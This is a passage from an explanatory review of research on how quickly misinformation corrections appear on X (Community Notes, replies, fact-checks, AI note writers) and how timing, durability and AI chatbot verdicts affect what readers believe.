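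The formula gives a rough idea of which stage would be more useful to shorten. With both delays, a note appears at 17.6 hours and prevents about 7% of reposts. If raters decided instantly but writing still took 10.4 hours, the note would prevent 18%. If somebody wrote the note instantly but rating still took 7.2 hours, it would prevent 26%, which would still leave most of the spread untouched. These figures use the general effect of 62%. The 2024 version of Chuai's study found 56% for health posts, which would make all three figures slightly smaller.

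Health claims also arrive in bursts. Wu and colleagues found that the number of posts with proposed notes jumped around outbreaks, vaccine news and policy disputes. Contributors therefore have the most work when delays are most harmful.

#### Replies that arrive within minutes

Ordinary users often object to a misleading post long before anyone writes a Community Note. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts. They trained a program to find replies that disputed the post and gave a reason or evidence, so "fake news!" alone didn't count. The program agreed with human labels about 91% of the time on a test of 100 replies.

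The first correcting reply came after a median of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, while the first note was written after a median of 9.7 hours. On 99.4% of the posts, a correcting reply came before the note. By the time a typical note was written, posts had received an average of 70 correcting replies. The median was only 15.5, so a few very popular posts pulled the average up.

Corrections are easier to post quickly when nobody checks them. The program counted replies that tried to correct a post, whether or not they were accurate, and Zhang and colleagues warn that people could flood a report of a real event with plausible comments calling it fake. Only 359 of the posts had a reply that linked to a fact-checking site. Half of those replies came after the first note had been written, so replies backed by a published check were not much faster than notes.

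Correcting replies could still help decide what to check first. Their share of all replies is more useful than their presence, since 79% of ordinary posts with no notes also received at least one correcting reply within two hours. The share was about 15% for the misleading posts, 1.5% for the ordinary ones, and 20% for posts where contributors had proposed a note but none became visible. So a high share suggests that people dispute a post, but not that raters will agree on a correction. The study did not measure whether the replies reduced sharing, and many people who repost something may never open the replies.

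#### Professional fact-checks

Professional fact-checks usually take longer still. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) tracked election rumours on X and recorded when the first fact-check of each one came out. The median fact-check appeared three days after the rumour had peaked, when 79% of the posts about it had already been published. Even a fact-check that immediately stopped all further posting could have prevented only the remaining 21%. Posting had also begun to fall before the fact-check came out, so it would be wrong to credit the fact-check with the decline.

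An earlier study, *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021), found that fact-checkers had arrived sooner. When the first fact-check appeared in a country, claims from 2020 had received, on average, 35% of their total online attention there. The results may differ because this study measured attention to claims, while the other measured posts about an election rumour. Election rumours may also fade faster than other claims. Neither figure is a general estimate of how late fact-checkers are.

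Claims also circulate for longer than individual posts. A fact-check published three days after a rumour peaks is too late to counter the original posts, but it will be ready for anyone who may repeat the rumour next month. Community Notes already depend on such work. Borenstein and colleagues found that at least 5% of English notes on misleading posts linked to a professional fact-check, with a share of 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other long-running stories were about twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. If professional fact-checking organisations close, contributors will have to do more of this research themselves, and notes on difficult claims could take longer.

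### AI writers and the wait

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025, after the period that Chuai and colleagues studied. Miller and colleagues report that 86% more notes became visible each day in September 2026 than just before the change. The figure includes notes by both people and software, so other causes may have contributed. If the additional notes were as effective as the old ones, notes overall would have prevented 86% more reposts, even if they appeared no faster.

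The evidence that notes also appear sooner is much weaker. An AI writer can draft a note quickly, but it has to wait for the post to reach one of X's feeds. The typical post entered the largest feed just over three hours after publication. Based on the formula, about 31% of its reposts would normally have happened by then. For the smallest feed, at about ten hours, the figure would be about 70%. But one in ten posts reached the largest feed within nine minutes, early enough for a correction to affect almost all of the spread.

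Writing notes on such new posts can be hard because there may be little evidence or interest yet. The Community Writer, X's main AI writer, therefore tries again 45 minutes later on some posts that it first examined within 45 minutes of publication. By then, users may have suggested sources. Of the posts where the writer submitted a note on its second attempt, 5.2% ended up with a visible note, about half the rate for the largest feed.

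Miller and colleagues also found that when the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first among the AI writers 95% of the time, excluding notes that their authors later deleted. They attribute its large share of views to this speed. However, its share of views was only three percentage points above its share of visible notes, and this difference may partly reflect which posts it chose.

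Drafting a note first doesn't guarantee that readers see a correction sooner. In the R Street Institute's data, AI notes took almost as long to get a verdict as human ones, and Li and Bakker's AI writer usually proposed its notes after people had proposed theirs.

To find out whether the wait has become shorter, researchers would need to measure the time from post to visible note in 2026 the same way Chuai and colleagues did for 2022 to 2024. They could do this because X publishes the times at which notes change status. Miller and colleagues compare writers during a single month, so their results can't show whether the wait has changed. Researchers would have to compare similar posts, because AI writers now cover many that people would have ignored. If those posts receive notes slowly, the median delay could rise even while popular posts get corrections faster than before.

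## When a correction changes what readers believe

A quick verdict can keep some people from seeing a false claim. For people who have already seen it, the correction has to change their minds, and they have to remember it. Researchers test this by showing participants headlines, giving some participants a verdict, and asking what they believe immediately afterward or weeks later.

### Before, during or after the headline

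Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested whether the effect of a verdict depends on when readers see it. They ran two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 people in total. Participants read 36 headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. Half of the headlines were true stories from mainstream outlets, and Snopes had identified the other half as fabricated.

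Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag on a separate screen just before each headline. Others saw the tag alongside the headline, and others saw it on a separate screen just after rating the headline. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

| When the tag appeared | Misjudged headlines a week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| Before | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second |
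| During | 8.6% fewer |
| After | 25.3% fewer |

These percentages are relative, and the changes in the ratings themselves were small. Tags shown after a false headline lowered its rating by 0.12 points on the four-point scale, and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. People clearly believed true headlines more when the tag came afterwards than when it came alongside. For false headlines, the experiments show only that tags worked worst when shown beforehand.

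Brashier and colleagues think a tag shown after a headline works as feedback, because readers have already judged the headline and then learn whether they were right. Surprise makes the answer easier to remember, both for people who were confidently wrong and for people who guessed correctly but hesitantly. Someone who sees "false" first may barely read the headline, and so never connect it with the tag. The results fit better with the idea that people store both the claim and the correction, and that their memory of the correction fades, than with the idea that people refuse to give up false beliefs. If refusal were the cause, tags shown before the headline should have worked best, since readers would have had no belief to give up.

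Later tests partly support this. In *The timing of fact-checking feedback and its consequences for underlying memory processes*, Nadarevic and Fazio showed people statements about products, with the verdict before or after each one. People who saw the verdict afterwards remembered both the statements and the verdicts better.

Pillai, Brown-Schmidt and Fazio (2021), in *Does wording matter?*, expected the opposite result from a related test. They rewrote PolitiFact's tweets to put the verdict either at the start of the sentence or after the claim. People remembered both versions equally well after one week and after three. But the tweets were so short that readers had little chance to judge the claim before reaching the verdict, so the test provides little evidence about feedback.

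The least favourable result comes from *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, which followed 418 people for two weeks. They saw 12 true headlines and three invented ones, with a warning before, during or after each invented one, depending on their group. Two weeks later, people warned after the false headlines believed them about as much as people warned before, and people warned during believed them slightly more. Warnings before or during the headlines had at first made people almost as sceptical of false stories that suited their own party as of those that suited the other, but by then the partisan gap had returned.

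This conflicts with Brashier's finding that "before" was the worst timing. The conflict over the value of "after" is weaker, because only the false headlines in this experiment carried warnings, and Brashier's clearest gains were on true ones. The main analysis also used just two false headlines. Because every participant received warnings, the experiment can't show how much any of the warnings helped in the long run.

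### Two kinds of timing

In these experiments, "after" means seconds after a person has read a headline, whereas a late Community Note appears many hours after the post was published. A result favoring "after" is therefore not a reason to delay a fact-check. A platform that had a verdict two hours after publication could still let each person read the post before revealing the tag.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a false claim would reach 10,000 people and 40% of them would believe it. An early label appears after 1,000 people have seen the post and slows sharing, so only 4,000 more see it. These 4,000 see the label with the post, and 30% of them believe the claim. A late correction comes after all 10,000 have seen the post, but it is more persuasive, and only 25% still believe the claim afterwards.

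| Correction | People exposed | Share who still believe it | Believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Early label | 5,000 | 32% | 1,600 |
| Late correction sent to everyone exposed | 10,000 | 25% | 2,500 |
| Early label, plus a follow-up to the first 1,000 | 5,000 | 29% | 1,450 |

The late correction works better on each person, but the early label leaves fewer believers because half of the audience never sees the claim. The example also overstates the late correction's effect, since many people who saw the post will never see the correction. If it reached only half of them, 3,250 would still believe the claim.

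### How long corrections last

About half of a correction's effect is gone within a week. The largest body of evidence comes from eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 American election campaign. According to the *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, 48.9% of the initial effect on beliefs remained after a week. After more than two weeks the estimate was 34.3%, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Of the six corrections tested that late, only one still had a clear effect, and that effect had hardly faded. The errata withdraw the original article's conclusion that the effect was still detectable after two weeks, which was based on higher estimates of 66% and 50%.

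Forgetting seems to be a large part of why corrections lose their effect. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, had people rate headlines, read corrections and rate the headlines again, immediately and after a week or a month. Belief in the corrected headlines rose again over time, but after a month it was still lower than belief in uncorrected false headlines. When people recognised a correction at first but not a month later, their belief had returned to roughly its original level. People weren't randomly assigned to remember or forget corrections, so those who remembered them may also have read them more carefully.

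Wahlheim and colleagues compared three kinds of correction. One repeated the false claim with a label, another gave only the true version, and the third gave the labelled false claim followed by the true version. The effect of the third lasted best, though giving people more to look at may have helped. Repeating the false claim did not make people believe it. In the immediate test, both corrections that repeated it reduced belief in it more than the true version alone did.

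In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) tested fact-checks around the 2024 Paris Olympics. Their main analysis covered 606 people in the United States, France and South Africa, who rated posts before the games and saw a fact-check after each rating, the order that worked best in Brashier's study. Three weeks later, on a scale where 6 means "very inaccurate", participants rated the false claims they had seen debunked at 3.86 and new false claims at 3.79, a difference that could be due to chance. The fact-checks did have a lasting effect on ratings of two of the six debunked claims, one about a Covid vaccine requirement and one about a ban on an energy drink.

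The effect on true statements looked much larger. People gave a rating of 2.20 to true statements that a fact-check had confirmed and 3.40 to new ones. Wack and colleagues credit the fact-check rather than familiarity, but the confirmed statements were also the only true ones that people had seen before. Wahlheim and colleagues note that repetition alone makes both true and false statements seem truer. Repetition could therefore have exaggerated the benefit for true statements and hidden some of the benefit for false ones. To separate the effect of repetition from that of the fact-check, the study would have needed a group that saw the same posts twice without a fact-check.

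### Posts without a label

When a platform marks some stories as false, readers may also assume that somebody has checked the rest. Wack and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Pennycook and others that found this "implied truth effect". Labelling some headlines as "false" made people think the unlabelled ones were more accurate.

Even a slight rise in belief in unlabeled posts could matter, because most false posts never get a label. Suppose a platform labels 5 of 100 false posts, and each label lowers the share of readers who believe the post by 20 percentage points. If belief in each of the other 95 rose by just over one point, the harm would cancel out the benefit, assuming all the posts had equal audiences. The rise may be smaller when labels are that rare, though, because readers can infer very little from a missing label.

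As a remedy, Pennycook's study also tested labeling true headlines "verified". Brashier's and Wack's results suggest that such labels have lasting benefits of their own. But fact-checkers would have to spend time confirming true stories, and they already can't keep up with the false ones.

Fact-checks had another small side effect in the Olympics experiment. People who had seen a claim debunked guessed that about 2 more in every 100 of their fellow citizens would believe it.

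### When an AI verdict is wrong or unsure

Chatbots have removed most of the wait for a verdict. Grok usually answers within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. They found that the two bots directly contradicted each other on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, so some readers are getting quick answers that are wrong.

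*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on how such answers affect readers. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, another could choose whether to see them, a third saw fact-checks written by people, and a control group saw none. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

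ChatGPT was good at spotting false headlines but poor at recognising true ones.

| | Said "true" | Said "false" | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's verdicts made no significant difference, partly because some of their effects offset others. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points. When its verdict on a false headline was uncertain, belief rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share by 9.8, though these increases are based on only two headlines.

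ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, got quite different results with GPT-5.1. In two experiments with 705 Americans, people rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot that could search the web, and rated the headlines again. The researchers gave one chatbot a left-wing slant and the other a right-wing slant, each with a matching list of news sources. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one in the second. The chatbots labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the slant, the experiment and whether the headline was true.

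| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict from the chatbot lowered trust in a true headline as much as a right verdict raised it. The chatbot's political leaning made little difference, so people didn't avoid its mistakes by ignoring a chatbot with opposing politics.

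Accuracy probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. If a chatbot is right about 85% of true headlines and wrong about the other 15%, the figures from the first experiment give an average change in trust of

0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96 = 0.65

ChatGPT 3.5 was wrong about true headlines slightly more often than it was right, so it was unlikely to help readers. The study designs also differed. DeVerna's participants read a fixed answer and were compared with other people. Participants in He's study asked their own questions and then revised their own ratings, which may have encouraged them to follow the chatbot.

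The two studies also differ on the effect of uncertain verdicts, which are the honest answer to many new claims. ChatGPT's unsure answers often said that a story was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it, and readers may have taken this as mild support. GPT-5.1's answers opened with the word "unverifiable", which usually lowered trust, even in some true stories. A fast system that declines to judge can therefore still change what people believe, and its wording may affect whether they believe a story more or less.

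The results of He's study are probably too favourable for breaking news. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and the chatbots had instructions to cite such sites where possible. Without a fact-check to cite, a chatbot would probably be wrong or unsure more often. A publisher deciding whether to wait would also have to consider which mistakes are worse. An average gain in trust does little for someone whose accurate warning about a polling place has been labelled false.

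Explanations don't reliably protect readers from error. Si, Goyal and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested 80 crowdworkers and found that a model's explanations helped them check claims except when the explanations were convincing and wrong. Relying on AI may also weaken people's own judgement over time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) describes a month-long study in which 67 people judged news items with and without an AI system. They did 21% better with its help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small and needs repeating before anyone concludes that AI help caused the decline.

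### From surveys to real platforms

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone reads the headline and the correction because the researchers pay them to, but on a real platform people scroll past both. Brashier and colleagues warn that this could shrink the advantage of showing the correction after the headline, because someone who never judged the headline has nothing to compare the correction with.

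People on platforms also choose which corrections they see. When DeVerna and colleagues made the AI verdicts optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them and the rest opened few. In He's second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. *Fact-check?* cites research finding that Grok's public answers often reach only small audiences, so even an answer that comes in seconds may miss most of the people who saw the post.

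Surveys can measure what people say they would share, but not what they actually share or how others react. Borenstein and colleagues summarise experiments in which Community Notes made people better at recognising misleading posts and readers trusted notes more than flags without context. They also cite two reactions that a survey can't detect if it shows each person a headline alone. Research on X found that visible notes led people to post angrier replies, and another study found that authors gained followers and likes after their posts received a note.

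Repost counts are an imperfect measure of belief, because some people may still believe a corrected post but not want to be seen sharing it. To connect sharing with belief, a platform would have to randomly vary when real users see a correction, record what they share, and ask them a week later what they believe.
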